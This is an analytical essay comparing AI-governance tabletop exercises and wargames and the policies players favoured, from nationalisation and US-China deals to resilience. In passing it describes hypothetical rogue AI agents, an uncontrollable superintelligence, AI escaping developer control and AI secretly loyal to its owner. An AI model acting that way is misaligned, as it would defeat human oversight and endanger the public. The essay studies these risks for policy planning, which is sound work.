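Robot Insurgency provides the clearest evidence that the threat shaped the response, because the same people played both turns. While China was a suspect, war with China was a serious possibility. Once the players learned that AI agents were responsible, every group considered cooperation with China vital, though nothing about China had changed. Comparisons between the scenarios are weaker evidence because their players and problems differed.

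Players in Two Moonshots chose between racing China and making a deal with it. Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift begin after the dangerous system or virus has escaped, when controlling its developer can do little about the immediate harm. Players turned instead to backups, targeted shutdowns, detection and medical countermeasures. They might still support state control or a treaty to prevent such an emergency, but their choices suggest that a government that concentrates on controlling AI development will also need hospitals, power companies and local authorities that can cope when that control fails.

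## Exercises with other players: European and Canadian officials, business and campaigners

Since 2025, organisers have also run exercises for people with less power over AI companies than the American government has. The players in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency advised an American president, who has some power over the companies building the most advanced AI because many of them are American. A Dutch or Canadian minister has much less, and an insurer or an animal charity has almost none.

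### When the government has backed the dangerous model

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in the two-turn "Day After" format.

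In the crisis, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government has publicly backed and funded the company that developed the model.

The officials first had trouble deciding whether this was a national crisis. Criminals attack computer systems every day, and nobody had agreed beforehand when such attacks would become a problem for the cabinet instead of the police and the cyber agencies. The players debated this when they could have been responding, so they wanted governments to set thresholds in advance, such as the number of hospitals that lose their computer systems in one week.

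To act against the company, the ministers would have to admit that their own oversight had failed and accept the political and economic consequences of damaging a business they had called strategic. They also had no reliable way to find out how dangerous FlowGPT was, because they depended on the developer's own assessment, which might be biased, and on whatever else the developer chose to tell them.

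This complicates the case for nationalisation. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to favour it partly because companies in their games deceived governments about safety. The European players had a milder form of state involvement, which gave them a conflict of interest but not the facts. Full ownership would entitle a government to see everything, but would also make it responsible for the dangerous model, and so even more reluctant to admit the danger.

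The officials did see public funding and procurement as possible leverage for getting more information out of developers. A ministry could, for example, pay a grant only if the company reports misuse within a day and lets outsiders test its models. It would have to set these conditions early, because a company that already has the money has less reason to agree.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safeguards. The ministers' leverage over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use, since criminals can switch to the rival model. Some players had proposed restricting access to FlowGPT to protect vulnerable systems, but after the rival's release this would mostly inconvenience honest users.

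Much of what the officials wanted would still help, however. They asked for a review of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were to AI-enabled attacks, because without one the agencies couldn't tell what to protect first. They also proposed simulating attacks on critical systems. The players found that giving the organisations most at risk specific, practical information was more useful than issuing a broad warning or saying nothing. For example, telling a hospital to update a particular program tonight helps it more than advising it to be vigilant.

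The players wanted international arrangements that could start working quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. Deciding whom to include was hard. A government could share intelligence about the attacks with a few trusted allies, or much more widely, even with potential adversaries. A smaller group is less likely to leak, but it leaves out countries whose help may be needed to stop criminals operating from their territory.

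The second turn fills a gap in Intelligence Rising, whose designers found it hard to represent firms that release open-weight models. It shows how quickly control over one developer can lose its value. But the release is scripted, so the players couldn't try to prevent it, for instance by approaching the competitor's home government.

The scenario also puts its players in a better position than most European governments, which have no leading AI company of their own. For those governments, FlowGPT would be a foreign product that they hadn't funded and couldn't easily inspect. The second turn is closer to their usual situation than the first.

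The request for independent testing matches a complaint by the Center for European Policy Analysis, which argues in *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* that Europe has legal authority over advanced models but no trusted body to test sensitive ones under conditions that companies and security agencies would accept. Britain has such a body, the AI Security Institute, and signed an agreement with the United States in 2024 to cooperate on tests. The institute also helped to develop the FlowGPT exercises, so it may have influenced what the players thought was missing. They might well have reached the same conclusion anyway, because the scenario left them dependent on the developer for the facts.

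### Canada considers superintelligence

The exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 dealt with far more extreme situations. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people spent a full day on it, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the discussions at length but doesn't identify the speakers, so readers can't tell whether an idea came from an intelligence officer or someone at an AI company.

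The day was closer to a structured discussion than a war game. Groups considered descriptions of the world in 2030 and talked about the risks and what governments should do, but no opponent responded to their ideas.

The organisers built these descriptions from three uncertainties. AI capabilities might stall, plateau, keep advancing fast, reach AGI, or go on to superintelligence. People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably. And the most advanced systems might belong to many developers, to two, or to one. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which the organisers chose five:

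- *AI Stall.* AI is only slightly more capable than in 2026, but people use it almost everywhere.
- *Precarious Precipice.* AI outperforms people at a growing share of computer work. Experts disagree about whether progress is slowing or about to accelerate.
- *Hypercompetition.* Several superintelligent systems exist, and their owners can control them. Participants discussed one version in which the owners are rival companies and another in which they are the American and Chinese governments.
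- *Hyperpower.* There is only one superintelligence, and its owner can control it. One version puts it in the United States and another in China.
- *Rogue ASI.* Nobody can control the superintelligence ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence).

Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence built by 2030, but they included the possibility because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. They also favoured extreme scenarios in general, because they think governments usually neglect them. That is a good reason to discuss such scenarios, but the focus on them makes the day's proposals weak evidence of what participants thought Canada should do first.

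The proposals became more drastic as the AI became more powerful. For AI Stall, participants wanted the government to keep skilled staff, study the effects on jobs, and share information between the security services and companies. For Precarious Precipice, they added licences for developing and deploying AI, stronger support for housing and incomes, and an incident-reporting system modelled on the one in aviation. They also worried that middle powers (countries with some international influence but much less than a superpower) would be caught between rival blocs.

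When participants discussed companies that control superintelligence, some expected governments to try to nationalise such a company once they understood the strategic importance of its technology. A takeover could create tension between countries, so participants recommended reaching agreements about nationalisation beforehand. This is sensible for Canada, which would have no say if the United States nationalised an American company but would have to live with the consequences.

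In one Hyperpower discussion, participants imagined an American superintelligence and saw possible benefits, although they feared that a rival might start a nuclear war to stop the United States before its lead grew too large. In the other, they imagined a Chinese one and saw no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Participants assumed the United States was an ally with similar values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some answered that Canada could only hope to be on America's good side by then. In the discussion of rival governments, participants had listed the annexation of territory by the leading nation as a danger, with no exception for allies.

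Participants mostly suggested responding to a Chinese superintelligence with diplomacy. They proposed that countries with difficult relations with China jointly press it to stop using the system or to accept safe terms of use. It's hard to see why China would agree, because the scenario assumes that anyone who controls a superintelligence has "effective omnipotence" over anyone who doesn't. A coalition of countries without one would have nothing to bargain with. If that assumption is right, proposals are useful only if governments carry them out before anyone builds a superintelligence.

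Participants who discussed a rogue superintelligence came close to saying this. They considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but accepted that mass starvation would follow. They also suggested non-digital backups, stockpiles and citizen defence brigades, and one compared such preparations to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. But they thought it most important to avoid the situation through international agreements. Several suggested that less capable AI agents could monitor an agreement, so that monitoring could continue even if the countries stopped cooperating.

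### What a middle power could do in advance

Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. This is about as centralised as a response can be, and Canada can't achieve it without at least the United States and China. So they recommend that, if the leading powers aren't willing yet, other governments lay the foundations for agreements those powers could join later.

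Some of the participants' ideas would suit this role. They wanted open international monitoring of AI capabilities, with concrete measurements and a planned response for each threshold. A group of middle powers could start designing such a system without waiting for the United States or China, but the system would need data from American and Chinese companies to be of much use. At home, participants suggested setting up a government office for AI and designating some AI laboratories as critical infrastructure, so that these laboratories could share information relevant to national security.

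It's harder to tell how much of the support for international cooperation came from the participants. The published scenarios and their suggested policies are adapted from a background paper that participants received before the workshop. International cooperation is among the main responses to every superintelligence scenario. Duncan Cass-Beggs had also co-written a proposal for an international convention on AI in 2024, the year before the workshop. The separate notes on each discussion are better evidence of what participants thought. Cooperation comes up often in those notes too, but they don't record how many people supported each idea.

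In the closing session, one participant pointed out that the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence "in fewest hands". The summary of the discussions also particularly emphasizes distributed control. The discussions themselves are less clear on this, since participants expected two governments with superintelligence to get into an arms race and perhaps attack each other pre-emptively, and competing companies to neglect safety. Spreading control among several owners makes it harder for one of them to become a tyrant, but it also creates more rivals who might start a war or make a fatal mistake.

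Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest combining the two aims by having a single international organisation control the most powerful AI. Its members would include rival military superpowers, each able to threaten retaliation if another tried to seize control. A country like Canada might get a seat, which is more than it would have if Washington or Beijing controlled the AI alone. But its protection would still depend on the superpowers continuing to distrust each other, because Canada couldn't do much if they decided to share control among themselves.

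### What businesses and civil society could do

RAND's series of exercises has included industry leaders as well as officials, according to Girven. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) ask what businesses and civil society could do about risks that governments probably can't manage alone in time. They draw on observations from five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research, so their proposals are not a record of what players chose.

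Most of the responsibility falls on the companies that build or use AI. Cloud providers, developers of the most advanced models, and firms that use AI for high-risk purposes could each have a dedicated AI risk team and a formal way for staff to warn senior managers. They could also write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A small firm could begin by putting a named executive in charge, listing all its uses of AI, and working out which are risky. It would also need a procedure that lets a person override the AI on important decisions.

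The list of uses would have helped the players in Robot Insurgency, who didn't know which machines to shut down. If companies kept such lists, the government could at least ask the companies for them.

Cibralic and colleagues also want customers, investors and insurers to reward developers that manage risk well. For example, a bank could refuse to buy a model that has no safety case, and an insurer could charge more to cover it. Employers, unions, charities and professional bodies would focus on the social effects. They could plan for job losses, retrain workers, help communities withstand shocks, and give people credible information about AI.

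Cibralic and colleagues looked only for actions that are possible under existing laws and market conditions. This makes the advice practical, but it excludes licensing laws, nationalisation and treaties from the start, so their absence is not evidence that businesspeople or charities oppose them.

I'd trust the market incentives least in a race. A hospital can make itself safer by insisting on human override, whatever other hospitals do, but if it refuses to buy from careless developers, it may just lose access to the best model. The pressure works only if many large customers and insurers demand roughly the same things. Cibralic and colleagues do separate the minimum that organisations should do now from later steps that need coordination. But in Intelligence Rising, companies cut corners on safety when they thought they were close to winning, and a higher insurance premium would probably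 not have stopped them.

### Animal campaigners in a race between superpowers

Animal movement leaders played a version of the AI Futures Project's exercise in Warsaw in September 2025. Hardly any other players in these exercises share their goal of protecting animals. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the exercise to test whether campaigners' strategies would still work amid fast AI progress and international tension. According to *AGI Animals Wargame*, 19 people played four rounds in three hours, most of them in pairs. They played campaigners and their funders, governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, and the media. The organisers assigned roles based on what each player already knew.

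The game starts in January 2029, as China is introducing Golden Wing, an AI-based system for farming caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. Campaigners expected to fight it with familiar methods, but most of these failed.

The campaigners launched huge campaigns against Golden Wing in several African regions, but consumers cared more about cheap, readily available chicken. An attempted undercover investigation in China failed. In the first round, the US president issued an executive order banning cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells. The ban removed an important alternative to farming, and the campaigners never found a way to reverse it. The United States also refused to import Golden Wing chicken, but it did so to oppose China, and the refusal led American meat companies to build similar systems.

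The European Union had more success. When it blocked Golden Wing chicken under its regulations, China offered a cage-free version to get into the European market. Campaigners had failed to achieve this kind of change with mass campaigns. The EU could offer China market access, which suggests that the campaigners might have done better to direct more of their effort at EU regulators.

Their cleverest move was a strike by vegan employees at a major AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming. It worked briefly, but after the second round the exercise's organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI. The company no longer needed the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them. This removed one of the few checks on a powerful chief executive, the ability of employees to refuse to work.

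In the exercise, employees of AI companies who cared about animals became extremely rich and gave the campaigners hundreds of millions of dollars. Later, the US government revoked or froze the non-profit status of some groups, largely because the meat industry lobbied for it, and major funders paused their support for animal rights organisations. One frustrated donor tried to assassinate the president. A coalition that animal welfare and animal rights groups had formed early on helped the movement keep going.

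The movement's goals advanced most where governments had their own reasons to support them. As the risk of war grew, many countries invested in alternative proteins, mainly to secure their food supply rather than to improve animal welfare, and AI sped up the development of new products. Campaigners and meat companies began to define measures of welfare for AI-run farms, but the work lost momentum because no law or commitment from retailers required anyone to use them.

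By the final round, a short-lived agreement to pause AI development had collapsed, China was stockpiling food, and a third world war seemed close. An earlier run of the animal scenario had ended similarly.

The campaigners were right to worry about this, but the game's format made things harder for them. The game was based on an exercise about a race between the United States and China, and the organisers decided in advance that AGI would arrive halfway through, so campaigns that normally take years had no time to work. One player also doubted that any of the animal organisations in the game had prepared a proper strategy, so the game may have tested improvisation more than the movement's actual plans. People from the animal movement played all the presidents, executives and generals, and may have made them more hostile, or more indifferent, than real ones would be.

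Sentient Futures says that next time it would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the AI race. This would give campaigners more to do, but it could hide the most important result. If governments in a real crisis ignored animal welfare, a game that forced players to consider it would leave campaigners badly prepared.

The organisers advise campaigners to build relationships with AI companies, prepare for sudden large donations, and present the movement's goals as a contribution to food security. They also warn against making enemies of powerful people. This is reasonable advice for surviving a crisis, but it leaves campaigners dependent on the goodwill of companies and governments. The strike, their most effective form of pressure on an AI company, would put that goodwill at risk.

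### Control, information and timing

The Canadian exercise produced the strongest demands for control over developers, including licences and a worldwide ban on superintelligence until it is safe enough. But Canada could impose very little of this outside its own borders. The European officials had a leading developer in their own country, but the priorities that Shamir and colleagues list don't include taking it over. The officials wanted better information from it, independent testing, and stronger defences in case these failed.

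Like the American players in Two Moonshots, both groups of officials wanted information about AI that didn't depend on the developers' word. Such information helps a superpower decide how to use its power, but it may be the most valuable thing a middle power can realistically get, because the country could then warn its hospitals and power companies even if it had no influence over the developer. The Warsaw campaigners needed influence more than information, because they usually knew what the governments and companies were doing but couldn't stop them.

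Timing also mattered more for these players than for Washington. The European ministers lost their leverage when the open-weight rival appeared, and the striking employees lost theirs when AGI arrived. In the Canadian scenarios, a country without a superintelligence could do almost nothing once someone else had one. A superpower that acts late may still be able to take over a company or offer its rival a deal. Weaker players have to use their influence earlier, when the danger is less obvious and it's harder to persuade anyone to act.

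The Europeans were given a scenario about criminals and the Canadians one about superintelligence, and American players given either scenario might have given similar answers to theirs. RAND could test this fairly cheaply by running the FlowGPT scenario in Washington, with an American company as the developer.

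## The solutions that recur, and those that seldom appear

The best-known solutions from these exercises are state control of AI companies and a deal between the United States and China. Players turned to these mainly in exercises about a race or superintelligence. They hardly ever chose a single AI project, though people outside the exercises argue about it a great deal.

### Nine exercises compared

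The table shows what players proposed or tried, whether or not it worked. It leaves out what the organisers themselves recommended afterwards. The marks mean the following:

- *Common:* the organisers report it in at least half of the runs, describe it as frequent or widespread, or list it among the players' main priorities.
- *Occasional:* they report it less often, or only from some of the players.
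- *Absent:* they say that nobody chose it, or the game gave players no way to choose it.
- *Not reported:* they don't mention it, so players may or may not have raised it.

| Exercise (runs covered) | State control or partnership | Single project | US–China agreement or pause | Sabotage or attack on the leader | Shutdown of systems | Government capacity to assess AI | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
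| Intelligence Rising (43) | Common | Occasional | Common | Common | Not reported | Occasional | Not reported |
| AI Futures Project (over 30) | Not reported | Not reported | Occasional | Common | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Two Moonshots (6) | Common | Not reported | Occasional | Not reported | Not reported | Common | Not reported |
| Robot Insurgency (4) | Occasional | Not reported | Not reported | Absent | Common | Common | Common |
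| Viral Uplift (10) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Common | Common |
| FlowGPT, Europe (3) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Absent | Occasional | Common | Common |
| Ottawa workshop (1) | Occasional | Not reported | Common | Not reported | Occasional | Occasional | Occasional |
| Red Kraken (1) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Common |
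| AGI Animals, Warsaw (1) | Occasional | Not reported | Occasional | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Common |

Some of these marks are debatable. Teams in Intelligence Rising often negotiated a treaty but rarely got one, so the mark would be "occasional" instead of "common" if only signed treaties counted. The mark for a single project in the same game is based on a few agreements to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In Robot Insurgency, every group wanted China's help against the rogue agents, but locking down networks together isn't an agreement to slow AI development. The players in Viral Uplift mostly wanted to monitor AI-enabled weapons, which is only part of being able to assess AI.

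A "not reported" mark also may not mean that an idea never came up. RAND's summaries of Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the FlowGPT games cover the main points and could easily leave out an idea that only one group raised. The four RAND rows cover only 23 of the hundreds of games that RAND has run.

Even so, players do not always converge on centralised control. State control or partnership is common in two of the nine exercises, an agreement between the United States and China in two, and a single project in none. Resilience is common in five and government capacity to assess AI in four. Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and the FlowGPT games produced mainly resilience and information-gathering. So did Red Kraken, but its players could only defend.

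### State control of companies

State control is meant to stop companies from racing each other and from hiding risks. It can also help keep spies out. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that companies without the government's help may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a trained model.

The US government might come close to nationalising AI development without owning the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the supply of whatever is essential to the work. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might use the Act to reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a leading model. People disagree about whether this would work, especially without the approval of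 Congress or the courts.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) recommends that governments promise not to nationalise AI companies. In this model, ordinary corporations develop AGI, and people, investment funds and governments all over the world buy shares in them. The host government still regulates the companies, and can block a dangerous product, insist on vetting staff, or halt work on more advanced models until the companies meet safety standards. But it promises not to seize the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

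Bostrom thinks the main strength of this arrangement is that it is a tidier version of how things already work. Courts and investors have long experience with property rights, while a new AGI agency would have to invent its procedures during a crisis. Powerful shareholders would defend the company's independence because their own money would be at stake. China could buy a share of the profits and votes, perhaps capped at 20 per cent for any one country, so it would have less reason to feel that it had to win the race.

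Bostrom also argues that open investment is fairer than nationalisation. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, had equal stakes in a nationalised project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

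That is a small advantage, and it concerns money more than control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and the most powerful class could go to founders and other key parties. If founders held 1 per cent of all shares, entirely in that class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer to spread votes widely, but founders may not agree to that.

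The promise not to nationalise would also be hardest to keep once a company had AGI, which is when it would matter most, because the government would then gain far more by seizing the company than it would today. Bostrom suggests making seizure less attractive, for example by putting many of the company's data centres abroad, where other governments could take them if the US government broke its word. This might deter a cautious president, but it would do less to deter one who believed that AGI would make the United States powerful enough to ignore the consequences.

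### A single project

Open investment can involve several companies or just one. In the one-company version, governments help a favoured firm buy up its competitors, which amounts to a single project in private hands. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions. Most supporters of a single project, however, have a government programme in mind. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

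The simplest argument for having a single Western AGI project is that it would have no domestic rivals to race against. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also describes a less obvious argument. If the West put all its AI chips into one project, it might extend its lead over China, and it could then use some of that lead to pause between human-level AI and superintelligence.

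A government-led American AI project works as a solution only if the country's lead over China grows and the government is willing to give up some of that lead. China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The American project might also be slow, with more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. And a government that had set up the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop just before it finished.

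Security is the other main attraction of a single project. One project has fewer security systems that can fail, and it would probably get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and China might attack before the defences were ready. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, but thinks China would try much harder. Merging the projects might therefore do more to protect models from criminals and weaker states than from China. The government could also set strict security standards for several companies and help them comply.

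Another argument for having fewer projects is that each one is a separate chance of disaster. If every project has a 10 per cent chance of building an AI that escapes control, the chance that at least one of five independent projects does so is 41 per cent. The true increase is probably smaller, because companies use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together. A single project might also be riskier than a typical company if nobody outside it could check its work.

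Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power, making it easier for a small group to seize power and keep it. At present, employees of competing companies have the expertise to notice if somebody has trained an AI to be secretly loyal to its owner. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models quickly, cheaply and to many people, while a project with no competitors could keep its best models for itself. A single project would also become much more entangled with the government than any one of several companies, because the president would have to divide limited attention among them.

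Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reasons to criticise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Forethought concludes that the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but its best guess is that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

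Supporters of a single project can reply that a good design would reduce these dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to have one but proposes safeguards for it. Congress would create a board of technical experts legally able to block the training of new models. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and work would continue past certain checkpoints only if the project team could show that it was safe. Employees could raise objections anonymously through a representative. A team that had no part in managing the risks would estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

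The project would also need a quick way to warn its leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent messages. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These safeguards would be most useful for preventing accidents, where the leaders want to know about a problem and would act on it. They offer less protection against leaders who want power for themselves. A board can forbid a training run, but somebody has to enforce the decision against the people who control the computers. Forethought makes a similar point about rules that would let many companies adapt and sell the project's models. Such rules would spread the benefits, but the government could cancel them, whereas a company with competitors can't simply decide to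 stop competing.

State leadership can also involve more than one project. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from an American policy group, proposes several government "moonshots" at once. It argues that AGI depends on more than hardware, so the country can support multiple attempts. This would preserve some variety in research but do little about the concentration of political power, because the programmes would answer to the president.

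None of these national projects ends the race with China. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project that several governments would run together. If China joined, such a project could deal with the races between both companies and countries. Bostrom doubts that the governments and investors who now hold power would agree to a fully international project, or that it could keep secrets if it recruited staff from nearly 200 countries. The project would also need the same trust between rivals as a treaty to slow down, and need it before work began.

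### An agreement to slow down

Each government may prefer a slower race but fear slowing down alone. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment in which two people who can't communicate each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each government values the outcome at 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If China slows down, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. The United States does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down.

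Verification helps because a government that catches the other cheating can start racing too. If it does, the cheater gets only 1 instead of 4. When inspectors have a chance *p* of catching a cheater in time, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors would catch more than one cheater in three.

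The detection rate needed to deter cheating depends heavily on the value of winning. If racing alone is worth 10, then cheating is worth 10 − 9*p*, and inspectors have to catch more than 78 per cent of cheaters. So an official who expects AGI to bring lasting dominance will insist on much stricter inspections than one who expects a lead of a few months. If both governments think a hurried AGI would probably escape control, racing alone may be worth less than 3. Neither would then want to cheat, provided each was confident that the other saw the same danger.

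The inspectors also have to work quickly enough to catch a cheater before it finishes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of interactions between the two countries. Repetition often makes cooperation easier, because each side can punish cheating in the next round. That threat stops working if one successful cheat could decide the race.

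Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but better software leaves few traces. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants an American AGI project to have a separate team working on verification, including controls built into the chips. This would be worth doing even if the government had no plans for a treaty, because it might change its mind if it discovered that its AI was unsafe.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, is more doubtful about how far cooperation can go (CNAS 2026). It expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in tension, and warns against "unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation". It recommends including AGI in talks with China and with allies, developing a technically sophisticated way to track progress towards AGI, and keeping American technology from helping Chinese AI. These measures fall far short of a pause and are closer to the back channel that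 the Robot Insurgency players wanted.

A government that can't get an agreement may consider force. CNAS wants an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop Chinese development. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the National Security Council to prepare options to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that another country has turned into weapons against the United States. Attacks are common in both of the race games in the table, so studying them is sensible. But if China learned of the preparations, it might hide its data centres, which would make a future agreement much harder to verify.

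### Resilience and information

A country can prepare to survive an AI crisis without first winning the race or reaching a deal with China. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) goes further and treats resilience as a core part of competing in AI.

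This fits what players wanted in Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift, but RAND ran those games and published both papers. Agreement from another organisation would be stronger evidence.

Resilience is useful even if officials are wrong about when AGI will arrive or who will build it, but it assumes that the disaster is survivable. Backup systems can keep a hospital open during a cyberattack, but they may be useless against a superintelligence that nobody can control. The "rideout" strategy also includes new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which China might see as another part of the race.

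Better information is useful alongside any of the other solutions, so the popularity of government expertise in the table is not evidence for or against centralised control. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends government expertise along with stronger infrastructure and more war games.

### What players seldom choose

A solution may be missing from the report of an exercise because the players rejected it, because they had no way to propose it, or because they discussed it and the organisers left it out. Only a rejection is evidence that the players found the solution unattractive.

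Players rejected delay most clearly in Intelligence Rising, where no team that was ready to deploy chose to wait because of imminent safety concerns. A company could instead decide years ahead which AI abilities would make it stop, and give someone outside its management the power to enforce that decision. It is unclear from the published results whether any team tried this.

Players in Intelligence Rising neglected audits rather than rejecting them, while those in Two Moonshots and the FlowGPT games badly wanted a reliable way to check what developers told them. People seem to value audits more when they have to respond to a developer's claim than when they are trying to win a race.

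Designing a serious audit also takes a lot of work. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams in a government project to report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a certain factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. In 2025, OpenAI's rules called for new tests after a twofold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in software. Anthropic's threshold was fourfold and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. An auditor would have to choose such a threshold and specify the tests. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report the results of their safety tests but did not specify which tests to run.

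None of the published accounts mentions players making developers liable for damage, though players in Intelligence Rising could have passed such a law and may have done so. Advisers in RAND's crisis games had little reason to suggest liability, because a court case takes far longer than the week or so they had. Liability might still make companies more careful before a crisis, but it would do much less to prevent a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company or destroy the courts.

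The exercises deal with using AI for defence, but seldom with making defensive tools widely available. In every run of Robot Insurgency, some players wanted AI to help defend against AI-enabled attacks, and Hodgson and colleagues also recommend using AI in cyber defence. But Smith and colleagues don't report anyone asking how a small hospital or water company would get these tools, and the rules of Red Kraken gave players no way to propose wide access. Access also matters to the debate about a single project, because a project without competitors would have less reason to sell good defences to everyone.

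Players in the "Day After" games could usually consider early preventive policy only after they knew which disaster to prevent. Intelligence Rising allowed early action, though governments didn't always keep it up. The Ottawa workshop gave participants the most freedom to suggest policies in advance. Players already in a crisis can't follow Cass-Beggs and da Mota's advice that governments start on the hardest scenarios immediately, because there may be little time left.

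## How the design of an exercise can favour centralised answers

Nationalisation and treaties came up most often in games about a race, and some of the design choices in those games would favour such answers whatever the players believed. Designers decide who is represented, how late the crisis starts, which options players see, how actions succeed and what counts as winning. Other design choices make central control harder, so design can't fully explain why players chose these answers.

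There is little evidence on this, because measuring a rule's effect means running the same game many times with and without it, and hardly anyone has done that for an AI exercise. But one can often work out from the rules which answers will succeed, and organisers have noticed a few things that help.

### Who has a seat

A player can only do what their role allows. The American team in Intelligence Rising can pass a law, take over a company or sign a treaty, and the players in RAND's "Day After" games can advise a president to do the same. Nobody in either exercise plays a hospital, an insurer, a court or a power company. A player who wants ten thousand hospitals to install better software has to persuade the facilitator that the hospitals would do it, but a government team can try to take over a company itself.

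The designers of Intelligence Rising tried other teams in the early free-form games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams with neither advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it had very few actions available. They think the real world may be similar, because few companies and governments have much power over AI. They think this is why a game with four teams can still produce plausible stories, but they also say that a full-scale war game with many more actors would be wise where possible.

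This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on what counts as an outcome. Intelligence Rising is about who builds the most advanced AI and whether it is safe. A team of hospitals could hardly affect that, though it might greatly affect how many people die in an AI-assisted attack along the way. The game reflects such differences mostly in a single number for global stability. The facilitator's opinions also strongly influenced the free-form games, so a facilitator who expected hospitals to be unimportant could easily have made them so.

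Other designers have met the same problem. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer, discusses The Endgame, a megagame (a role-playing game for dozens of people in many teams) by D. Scott Phoenix. About 40 players spend three rounds as AI companies, governments, investors and others. The game once had a European Union team, but its players apparently found little to do, which left the United States and China as the only states. In a test run in Berkeley, the two went to war early. The essayist suspects that having only two states presupposes a conflict between them, and would prefer several powers whose alliances can change. Having only two states also limits the solutions, because the only possible treaty is one between the United States and China.

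Three of Phoenix's players were "The Public". They spent two rounds complaining and worrying, then decided to launch a kind of coup against the US government, and the game ended before anyone settled whether it had worked. The author blames the game's structure, which gave every team the same kinds of action and the same amount of time, whether it represented a company or a whole population. One proposed remedy is a crowd of spectators who could vote, invest small sums and found their own AI companies. Investors would buy stakes in companies and get some say in what those companies do, and a journalist would interview the other players and write the news.

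Adding roles may not be enough, though. The Warsaw game had campaigners, meat producers and a media team, and the race between governments still decided most of what happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues may be right that such actors matter little, or a few new teams may be unable to do much when the organisers have already scheduled AGI for the middle of the game.

### One AI or millions

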